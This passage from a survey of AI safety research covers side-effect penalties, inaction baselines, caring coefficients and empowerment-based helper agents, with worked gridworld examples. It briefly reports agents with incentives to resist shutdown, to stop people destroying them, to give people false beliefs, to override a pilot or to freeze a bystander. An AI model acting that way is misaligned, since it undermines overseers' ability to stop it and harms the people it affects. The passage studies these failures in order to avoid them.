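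Here $N_i(s_T)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal of task $i$ from its current state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. Krakovna and colleagues made every state an equally likely goal. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of later tasks, and $D$ is 1 if the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise.

On its own, this reward brings back the sushi problem, because a later task might need the sushi. Take a world with two states, "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten", where the second follows from the first but not the other way round. The paper shows that the agent gains by preventing the meal whenever

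$$F(\text{on the belt}) > (1-\gamma)\, F(\text{eaten})$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves the person alone only if "eaten" is at least 100 times as likely to be the next goal.

The remedy is to compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows a *baseline policy*, such as always taking the no-op, for as long as the real agent has been working, and ends up in state $s'_T$. Both then attempt the later task, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have reached the goal. The value of task $i$ becomes

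$$V_i(s_T, s'_T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\big]$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the real agent has taken the sushi and could serve it in 2 steps. The reference agent can never serve it because the person ate it, so the task is worth 0 and the real agent gained nothing by taking the sushi. A task involving a vase that the reference agent could reach in 3 steps is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. This falls to 0 if the real agent breaks the vase, but stays at 0.729 if the real agent stands right beside it.

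The agent can therefore lose this reward by doing worse than the reference agent but can't gain by doing better. Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an *interference incentive* if, when it has no task to do, some policy would earn more of the extra reward than the baseline policy. They prove that the agent has no such incentive in a world without randomness. In such a world, the method also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, so its main contribution is to justify that penalty.

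The tests used five gridworlds: the sushi belt, a vase on the shortest path, the box, and two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places it can't recover them from. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. The agent gets the *reversibility* reward for being able to return to the starting state.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
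|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Adding the baseline policy removed the interference without causing more side effects. The exact method needed too much memory for the largest puzzle. A neural network that estimated the values could handle that puzzle, but still caused about one side effect per episode. The tuning was more realistic than in the earlier experiments because a designer could do it without seeing a hidden score. Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for the neural network.

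However, none of the five worlds tests for offsetting. The future-task method uses the inaction baseline, so it can lead an agent to rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt. The paper acknowledges this and suggests giving the task reward in every state where the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue, so that the agent would lose reward by putting the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues raised three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that earns reward for as long as the job stays done has a reason to resist being switched off. The last objection seems the most serious, since a safety measure should not make an agent harder to stop.

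Other methods also allow some offsetting. Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the agent's effects would be compared with a world in which the vase is already safe. This works only if rewards are rare and come from completing the task. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to identify what follows from reaching the goal. The agent could then undo everything else, but somebody would have to supply the graph.

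*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would have a reason to close the door on its way out, but none to reverse changes from long ago. This protects other people, who may have made decisions that rely on those changes. If a robot cleared a path through a garden last spring, neighbours may now use it every day. However, the agent ignores anything that happens after the period ends.

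### Predicting what other people would have done

Both inaction baselines depend on knowing what would have happened without the agent's actions. In their first experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing. A robot among people would have to predict their behaviour, which is much harder.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and should not break the vase itself on the others. They conclude that the agent's effects should be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion without the agent, not with an average. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

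Lindner and colleagues worry about environments in which small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Moving around could eventually change the weather, so almost any action would lead to a very different world from the baseline. A high penalty weight would stop the agent from acting at all, and a low one would allow real damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over every disturbance that the agent didn't cause. Those disturbances presumably include other people's choices, so this conflicts with the aim of comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened on a particular occasion. Averaging seems easier to implement, but it makes it somewhat harder to tell whether the person or the agent broke the vase.

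Other people may also act differently because of what the agent does. In the earlier example of two delivery robots and a wheelchair ramp, the first robot appears harmless because an inaction baseline includes the second robot's move. Richens and colleagues hold the other party's behaviour fixed in a similar case, where Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Their comparison removes Alice's theft but keeps Eve's actual behaviour. Since Eve stole nothing, Bob still has his clubs in the comparison, so Alice harmed him.

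This rule doesn't suit every case. In another of their examples, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Alice's shot seems harmful if Eve's behaviour is held fixed, but merciful if Eve can respond. Richens and colleagues conclude that these are two kinds of harm and that the right comparison depends on which one is in question. A designer therefore has to decide whether the other agents in the baseline may respond.

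### When doing nothing does harm

All the no-op baselines face the objection that doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues raised it themselves with the example of a car on a winding road. At every moment, a no-op would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. A measure that also penalises gains would penalise the agent for steering, because the agent can do far more with an intact car than with a wreck.

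Lindner and colleagues extend the objection to any task that needs continuous control. It applies most strongly to stepwise inaction, which in effect compares each of a driver's actions with letting go of the wheel. The inaction baseline works better if the car was parked when the agent took over, but not if a human handed over control on the motorway. Rollouts have a similar fault, because an agent that jumps can't take its landing into account if the simulation has it do nothing after take-off. Lindner and colleagues suggest continuing the simulation with other policies, such as the agent's current one.

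The 2020 paper replies that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it, so it isn't a side effect. In the comments on her post, Vika compares inaction to never deploying the agent, and says that if someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact.

This is a good reply when the agent's inaction leaves the world as it would be without the agent. It doesn't in the car, because the passengers are moving at speed and nobody else is steering. Nor does it when a robot has stopped in a doorway. The robot takes the no-op at every step, but it blocks people who could get past if nobody had deployed it.

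One alternative is to base the comparison on what the agent owes people. Richens and colleagues compare the agent's action with a default action that varies with the situation. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, the default is giving him nothing, so she hasn't harmed him. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is handing them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment may harm a patient, while a passer-by with no duty of care who does nothing only fails to help. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default.

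*A Causal Analysis of Harm* measures harm against a default level of utility rather than a default action. In one of its examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him much more severely, so the car did no harm relative to a no-op baseline. Bob objects that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. The authors accept that people may disagree about the right default and count it as an advantage that their definition makes such disagreements explicit.

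Several proposals replace the no-op with something safer. An expert could write a default policy, such as following the road, but each task would need its own. In the same forum discussion, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's idea of using the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as a reference value. For driving, this makes more sense than comparing with an empty driver's seat, although Bob's 8 seconds would have been too short for a handover.

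*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a separate safe default for each kind of action a software agent can take. For sending an email, the default is to save a draft. For deleting a database table, it is only to record the proposed deletion. The agent incurs a charge based on how much riskier its action is than the default. A contract fixes the defaults in advance so that the operator can't choose the comparison that gives the lowest charge. The paper is theoretical, and somebody would still have to write a suitable default for every kind of action. Saving a draft is usually harmless, but not if the email contains a warning that the recipient needs that day.

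## How can an agent's reward include the welfare of others?

An impact penalty protects other people only indirectly, by discouraging change. A designer can instead add other people's prospects to the agent's reward, so the agent loses reward if it leaves them worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and published a revised version in 2022.

In their simplest setting, the acting agent works alone until it finishes its task. Others then use the same space, each following a fixed policy, like students who use a shared kitchen one after another. The acting agent has a list of value functions that the others might have, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. The list can cover several people or several guesses about what one person wants. The agent receives its own task reward $r_1$, multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$, at every step. On the step that ends its task in state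 $s'$, it receives

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \alpha_2\, F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ measures how well the others can do from there. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are *caring coefficients*. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent ignores everyone else. With $\alpha_1 = 0$, it ignores its own task reward.

There are three versions of $F$:

- average: $\sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$
- worst case: $\min_V V(s')$, over every $V$ with a probability above 0
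- losses only: $\sum_V P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state

Suppose that after a robot has finished with a trolley, either Ana or Ben will need it, with equal probability. Whoever needs it loses 1 point for each step they walk to fetch it. The robot can leave the trolley in three places, and its own reward is the same for all of them.

| Where the robot leaves it | Ana | Ben | Average | Worst case | Losses only |
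|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was at the start | −2 | −8 | −5 | −8 | **−5** |
| By Ben's door | −8 | −1 | **−4.5** | −8 | −8 |
| In the corridor | −5 | −5 | −5 | **−5** | −6.5 |

The robot picks a different place under each version. The losses-only version is the closest to an impact penalty because the robot gets no credit for saving Ben a walk. But the agent may still harm someone and then do just enough good to make up for it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out. They also compared versions in a gridworld where six agents take turns with a doll. Depending on the version, the acting agent left the doll near the majority, where the furthest agent had the shortest walk, or where it was.

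A designer who can tell the others apart can give each agent $i$ its own coefficient $\alpha_i$. The added reward is then

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

where $V_j^{(i)}$ is the $j$-th guess about agent $i$'s value function. Replacing the outer sum with a minimum gives the *worst-off-agent* version:

$$\gamma\, \min_i\, \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

This version averages the guesses about each person before comparing people, so one unlikely guess can't decide the outcome the way it can in the worst-case version. However, when values are positive, raising someone's coefficient can have the opposite of the intended effect. If Ana's prospects are worth 10 and Ben's 6, doubling Ben's coefficient raises his weighted value to 12, so the robot treats Ana as worse off and ignores Ben.

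### Tests in a shared kitchen

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the average version in four kitchen scenarios, with both coefficients set to 1. They compared it with a reward based on Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method, but without that method's baseline policy. That reward also includes the next cook's task, but as if the acting agent were going to do it. The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next cook.

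| Scenario | No added reward | Acting agent's abilities | Next cook's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge spoils the food | 0, impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook has a peanut allergy | 0, impossible | 1, impossible | 2, 0 |
| The next cook is shorter and needs the salt | 0, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next cook needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The peanut and salt scenarios show why it matters whether the reward uses the agent's own needs and abilities or those of other people. An agent with no peanut allergy only wipes the kitchen surfaces, but the next cook, who is allergic, needs them disinfected. A tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, which a shorter cook may not be able to reach. In these tests, though, the acting agent knew exactly what the next cook would need, so the results show that correct information about other people helps, but not that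 an agent can get it.

### The shared key

When everyone acts at the same time, the agent can't wait until the end to consider the others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore give it a share of the reward that each of the others probably received at every step:

$$r_{\text{sim}} = \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}(s,a,s')$$

This version needs guesses about the others' reward functions, $r_j^{(i)}$, instead of their value functions.

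They tested it in a gridworld with two agents, each of which has to make a box and leave. Both need wood, a hammer and the key to the factory, but there is only one key. An agent loses 1 point for each step, and 100 points if it can't finish because the key is gone. The acting agent learns with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and different values of $\alpha_2$, while the other agent follows a fixed policy.

| What the acting agent does | Acting agent | Other agent | Total |
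|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Leaving with the key gives the acting agent a score of $-24 - 123\alpha_2$, and returning it gives $-25 - 33\alpha_2$. Returning it is better when $90\alpha_2 > 1$, or $\alpha_2 > 1/90$. Letting the other agent go first gives $-33 - 25\alpha_2$, which is better than returning the key afterwards when $8\alpha_2 > 8$, or $\alpha_2 > 1$.

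The agent helps when $\alpha_2$ exceeds its own loss divided by the other agent's gain. Here it can save the other agent 90 points by giving up 1, so a very small coefficient is enough. Any value between 1/90 and 1 gives the same behaviour, so a designer wouldn't have to tune it carefully. Above 1, the agent values the other's reward more than its own and gives up 8 points to save the other agent 8, which leaves the total unchanged.

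Increasing the caring coefficient can also lower the agents' total reward. In a version of this world where the agents take turns, the acting agent can carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent. If the coefficient is high enough, the acting agent does this, and the two agents' average reward falls because the next agent could have fetched the materials with the same effort or less.

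### The garden and the fence

With three agents, caring for one can harm another. In another gridworld, the acting agent, a gardener and a passer-by walk one at a time from the same starting point to an exit, each losing 1 point per step. The shortest route passes through the gardener's garden, and the gardener loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and the passer-by coefficients of 1.

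When the gardener's coefficient is 0, the acting agent walks through the garden. When it is 1, the agent goes round. When it is 10, the agent also spends 50 points on building a fence, which forces the passer-by to go round too.

If the detour takes $k$ extra steps, the fence costs the acting agent 50 points and the passer-by $k$, and saves the gardener 20. The agent therefore builds it when

$$20\,\alpha_{\text{gardener}} > 50 + k$$

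If the gardener's coefficient is 1, the fence isn't worth building. At 10, the gardener's 20 points count as 200, and the agent builds the fence even though the three agents together lose at least 30 points. The passer-by's coefficient hasn't changed, but it is now a tenth of the gardener's. Raising one person's coefficient therefore gives everyone else's welfare less relative weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that designers could use the coefficients to treat people unfairly, or even to make an agent harm someone on purpose.

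### Protecting what people can do

A designer who doesn't know what people want may still know what they are able to do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rewarded the agent for leaving others able to use their skills. In their test, five others were equally likely to need the key to a mail room. The agent could leave the key in a nearby room that two of them could enter, in another room that four could enter, or in a distant common area open to all. It chose the first place when the weight on others' abilities was 1, the second when it was 5, and the third when it was 25. At a weight of 25, raising the share of people who can get the key from 80% to 100% is worth five steps of walking.

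This method still needs a list of skills. *Empowerment* avoids the list by measuring how much a person's actions can affect the future:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A_1, \dots, A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the person's next $T$ actions and the resulting state $S_T$, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. A person who can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and a person who can reach only one has 0.

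In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) added a person's empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to a helper's reward. They first tested this reward with a simulated person shut in by heavy blocks that a robot could move. They compared this robot with one that guessed the person's goal from their movements.

When blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, the guessing robot always succeeded if it had two candidate goals and one was correct. Its success rate fell to 55% if neither was correct, and to 50% if every cell was a candidate. Sometimes it put a block on the real goal, and the person then stood beside the block and gave no further clues. The empowerment robot succeeded in all 100 trials without any information about the goal, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the guessing robot had two candidate goals that included the right one.

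Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Empowerment was too slow to compute, so they used the variation in the craft's final position across ten random simulations as a rough substitute. Adding this term to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. When the term was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the pilot's attempts to land and hovered instead, because hovering keeps the craft easy to control.

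*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) acknowledges that the same conflict can arise whenever achieving a goal leaves someone with fewer options. A person who wants to sell a bicycle will be unable to ride it afterwards, so a helper rewarded only for empowering that person would have a reason to prevent the sale.

### Measuring choice by watching

Computing another agent's empowerment requires knowing its possible actions and simulating their effects. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) used measures of *choice* that a helper can estimate by watching the other agent, called the leader. One measure counts the states the leader might be in after $n$ steps. Another is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, which is higher when more states are about equally likely. The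 quickest measure is the entropy of the leader's next action.

In one gridworld, the leader can reach an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that opens a door. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch. In a second gridworld, the apple lies in a dead end that the leader can reach without help. A helper with a short horizon and a high discount factor blocked the entrance because the dead end offers the leader little choice. With a longer horizon, the helper moved out of the way. The method of Du and colleagues blocked the leader at two of the three horizons tested.

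The quickest measure also worked in larger worlds. In a foraging game where two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because the measure gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader was caught only occasionally.

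These measures depend on what the leader usually does rather than on everything it could do. By these measures, someone who always walks straight home would seem to have little choice, even if every street were open. A helper might then earn reward by making that person less predictable without giving them more freedom. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that their measures don't guarantee the leader more reward.

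### Empowering the user at a bystander's expense

Protecting one person's abilities can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 random layouts of a 5×5 grid. The assistant could move boxes to help the user, and its reward did not include the bystander. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

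| What the assistant could do | Share of layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the objective matters. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

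The random assistant is a debatable baseline. In some layouts, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the trained assistant leaves it there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant might have freed the bystander by accident, but the bystander is no worse off than it would be with no assistant. Some of the cases counted as disempowerment are therefore failures to help rather than harm, although in other layouts the assistant did block or freeze the bystander.

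As a remedy, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weights but note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. Designers who use empowerment instead of welfare therefore still have to choose caring coefficients.

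### Comparing one person's reward with another's

Even a caring coefficient of 1 can be unfair, because its effect depends on the units of the other person's reward. If the designer had written the gardener's loss as 200 instead of 20, the acting agent would have built the fence at a coefficient of 1. In the extreme case, one person's recorded gains are so large that the agent should serve nobody else. Philosophers call such a person a *utility monster*. The worst-off-agent version has the same problem, because the units also affect who seems worst off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the coefficients to correct for it, but they have no general way to choose the coefficients.

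Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reply by measuring everyone's abilities on the same scale. They define $C_h^g$ as the discounted probability that person $h$ will reach goal $g$ when trying to, which always lies between 0 and 1. With their suggested exponent of 2, a person's power is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \left(C_h^g\right)^2$$

Someone who can choose with certainty between four outcomes has 2 bits of power. They combine people's power as

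$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where a higher $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose $\xi = 2$ and four people have 1 bit each. The sum is $4 \times 2^{-2} = 1$, so $P = 0$. If one person drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, and $P$ falls below 0 however much power the other three gain. The agent therefore can't justify taking away one person's last choice by giving those three more.

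This removes the problem of units, but keeping the garden intact now counts as just one possible goal among many, even though the gardener cares about it far more than about most other things. The result also depends on which goals the designer lists, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a bad choice could mislead the agent. Their paper contains proofs and small theoretical examples but no experiments. They also expect that such an agent might stop people from destroying it, or give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people reach their goals.

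### Where the estimates come from

In most of their experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the other agents in advance and gave the acting agent the resulting value functions. For real-world use, they suggest estimating these functions by watching people, running simulations or asking large numbers of people. Inverse reinforcement learning could also help. But they did not try to build a realistic set of estimates, and they accept that an agent with bad estimates may do harm while being rewarded as if it were helping.

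An agent can still protect others when it is unsure what would harm them. Suppose the acting agent in the kitchen thinks there is a 10% chance that the next cook has a peanut allergy. Suppose also that disinfecting takes one extra step, with a penalty of 1 point, and that both coefficients are 1. Disinfecting is then worthwhile if an allergic cook would lose more than 10 points in a contaminated kitchen. But if nobody has put allergies on the list, the agent will never disinfect, however high its caring coefficient.

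An agent can measure people's empowerment without a list of what they want, but it still needs to know what each person can do. Yang and colleagues think this may be unrealistic with several bystanders. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that empowerment may depend on things people don't care about controlling. For example, a robot could earn reward by handing someone a box of switches that turn useless lights on and off.

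*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a way to estimate an agent's empowerment from text and finds that the estimates correlate strongly with success at web browsing and tool use. Researchers can therefore estimate empowerment outside gridworlds, but these estimates measure the agents' own empowerment, not that of the people the agents affect.

Estimating welfare is even harder when the other party is an AI system. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests whether AI agents show regard for each other's welfare. It assumes that things that are good for people, such as kindness and finishing a task, are also good for models, but acknowledges that this isn't certain.

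### A reason never to finish

In the setting where agents take turns, the acting agent receives the reward for others' prospects only when it finishes. If the value of those prospects is negative, as it is whenever the others lose a point with each step, the agent can avoid this loss by never finishing.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the average version if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty for the agent, and the agent has some policy that is certain to finish. Carrying on forever would then bring an infinite penalty, while finishing brings a finite one. Their experiments meet these conditions.

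With discounting, the proof no longer applies. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, each step gives a reward of −1, and the others' value, multiplied by the caring coefficient, is −150. Finishing on the next step is worth $-1 - 0.99 \times 150 = -149.5$, but carrying on forever is worth −100, so the agent never finishes. The reward for agents acting at the same time is safer in this respect, because the others' losses count whether or not the agent has finished.

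### Help that nobody asked for

The average and worst-case versions reward an agent for improving other people's prospects even if nobody wants its help, as with the fence the gardener never asked for. The losses-only version removes this reward, but it also removes the reason to do an easy favour, such as moving the trolley closer to Ben when Ana loses nothing by doing so.

Du and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which a robot clears a blocked hallway so that a person can walk down it, rather than carrying the person. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They took programs written by people, cut them at random points, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. They trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer was likely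 to have a real decision to make.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to the comparison assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. However, the method is designed to help the programmer and doesn't consider colleagues who depend on the same code.

An agent could also ask before acting. Heitzig and Potham show that their objective gives an agent a reason to ask, because people sometimes give orders by mistake. In one example, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

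But the next cook in the shared kitchen isn't there to ask. Turning on the oven takes the acting agent one step and saves the next cook two steps if they want to bake. With both coefficients at 1, the agent therefore turns it on if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the next cook will bake. The danger of leaving a hot oven unattended affects this decision only if the agent's estimates of other people's values include it.

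## How can self-interested and considerate behaviour be blended?

Caring coefficients require a designer to tell the agent what other people value and to fix the weights in advance. Other methods let the agent work out one or both of these itself, and they differ in what they blend. An agent can combine its own values with someone else's, or combine two sets of rewards before it learns any values. It can also start with two complete policies and either switch between them or mix their action probabilities.

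### Values: swapping places

The golden rule tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, turned it into an algorithm called Empathic DQN. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates Q-values. The agent trains one such network, $Q$, on its own reward in the usual way. After each step, it also constructs an imaginary state in which it has swapped positions with the other agent, and uses $Q$ to estimate how well it would do there. A second network, $Q_{emp}$, learns a weighted average of the two:

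$$Q_{emp}(s,a) \leftarrow \beta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big] + (1-\beta)\,\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_{swap},a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $s'_{swap}$ is the same state with the two agents swapped, and $\beta$ is the agent's *selfishness*. The agent takes the action with the highest $Q_{emp}$. With $\beta = 1$ it is an ordinary DQN, and with $\beta = 0$ only the other agent's position counts.

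In one test, a robot and a human share nine batteries. For each of them, the first battery collected is worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that already has five batteries would gain 0.5 from another, while a human with one would gain 0.9. The robot can learn about this difference by estimating what the battery would be worth in the human's place. The robot's and human's rewards were most equal at $\beta = 0.5$. At 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

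In the other test, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other, and a harmed cat leaves the room. The robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, up to 500 steps. The robot learns from its own injuries which positions are dangerous, so it can recognise when the cat is in one.

Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. More selfish robots survived longer, because the cat was the only danger in the room and harming it removed that danger. The less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually found a way to survive without harming the cat. This is a harder test than the kitchen and the shared-key world, where being considerate usually took the agent only an extra step or two. An ordinary DQN that lost 100 points for harming the cat also did less harm, but its designer had to anticipate harm to the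 cat.

The cat's random movement obscures a weakness in the update rule. $Q$ estimates how safe the robot would be in a room with something that wanders, but the cat is in a room with a robot that pursues a goal. If the robot has a reason to chase the cat, the cat's prospects are worse than the swapped estimate suggests.

### When the other agent needs something different

Swapping places assumes that what is good for one agent is good for another. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not be good for a cat. Two people may also disagree about whether a food is delicious. The same problem appeared in the shared kitchen, where an agent with no peanut allergy had no reason of its own to disinfect the surfaces.

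They suggest projecting only negative rewards, following the "silver rule" of not doing to others what you wouldn't want done to you. This would remove the robot's reason to plug in the cat, but it wouldn't give the robot a reason to leave the cat its food, because a robot loses nothing by going without food.

A recent test of projection gives more encouraging results. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents that could observe what others saw and did but not their rewards. Each agent learned a model of its own reward and applied it to the others' experiences. In a game called Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever. If enough agents pull at once, a door opens and everyone standing at it gets 10 points. Ordinary learners never pull the lever, because doing so only benefits others. The best projecting agents had learned from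 their own exits that the door was worth 10 points, and the group reached the highest possible total.

In a second game, Clean Up, apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Projecting agents produced about as many apples in this game as agents given the others' true rewards. In a third game, where apples regrow only if agents leave some uneaten, the agents given true rewards produced more apples than the projecting agents.

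Everyone in these games had the same reward function, so projection was accurate in principle. Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth 2 points instead of 1 for two of the five Clean Up agents. The projecting agents still produced a similar total and left the poorest agent better off than agents with true rewards did. But no method, with or without true rewards, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. Mohamed and colleagues leave open whether projection would mislead agents that did act on such differences. The test is also mild, since every agent likes apples and the projected reward is wrong only in size, whereas in the example of the cat and the wall socket it has the wrong sign.

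Projection also depends on what the agent can see. The gridworld robot could construct the swapped state even when the cat was out of sight, which a real robot couldn't do. One version of Mohamed and colleagues' agent, which disliked being ahead of or behind the others, estimated how well they would do in future by applying its own value function to their observations, which is close to swapping places with them. This worked well when every agent could see the whole map, but cooperation collapsed when each saw only the area around itself. The reward estimates were still accurate, and adding the same look-ahead to agents with true rewards also destroyed their cooperation, so the problem was the estimate of the future.

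Mohamed and colleagues also compared two ways to build in concern for others. The first adds it to the agent's reward, which changes both what the agent values and how it acts. The second changes only how strongly each past action is reinforced. Dislike of inequality worked only in the first, because the second never penalises the agent for being ahead. Simple benevolence did about as well or better in the second, which also kept working when the agent's view was restricted.

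### Rewards: a weight that depends on the situation

An agent that can infer others' rewards from their behaviour doesn't have to assume that they share its needs. *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) combined this inference with a weight that changes from one action to the next.

Their agent watches another agent, which follows a fixed policy, and fits Q-values that make its choices look likely. It then works backwards from these Q-values to a reward for each kind of event, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. Finally, it rescales the inferred rewards to the same overall size as its own and learns from the blend:

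$$R_{symp} = \beta R_{own} + (1-\beta) R_{other}$$

The weight comes from a comparison of how well off the two agents are after the action:

$$\beta = \text{sigmoid}(c\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{V_{other}(s') - V_{own}(s')}{\max_{s''} \left|V_{other}(s'') - V_{own}(s'')\right|}$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A learned model predicts the states $s''$ that the agent's available actions could lead to, and the denominator is the largest gap among these states. If the action leaves both agents equally well off, $\rho = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$. If it leaves the other agent better off, $\beta$ rises and the agent becomes more selfish. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the agent reacts.

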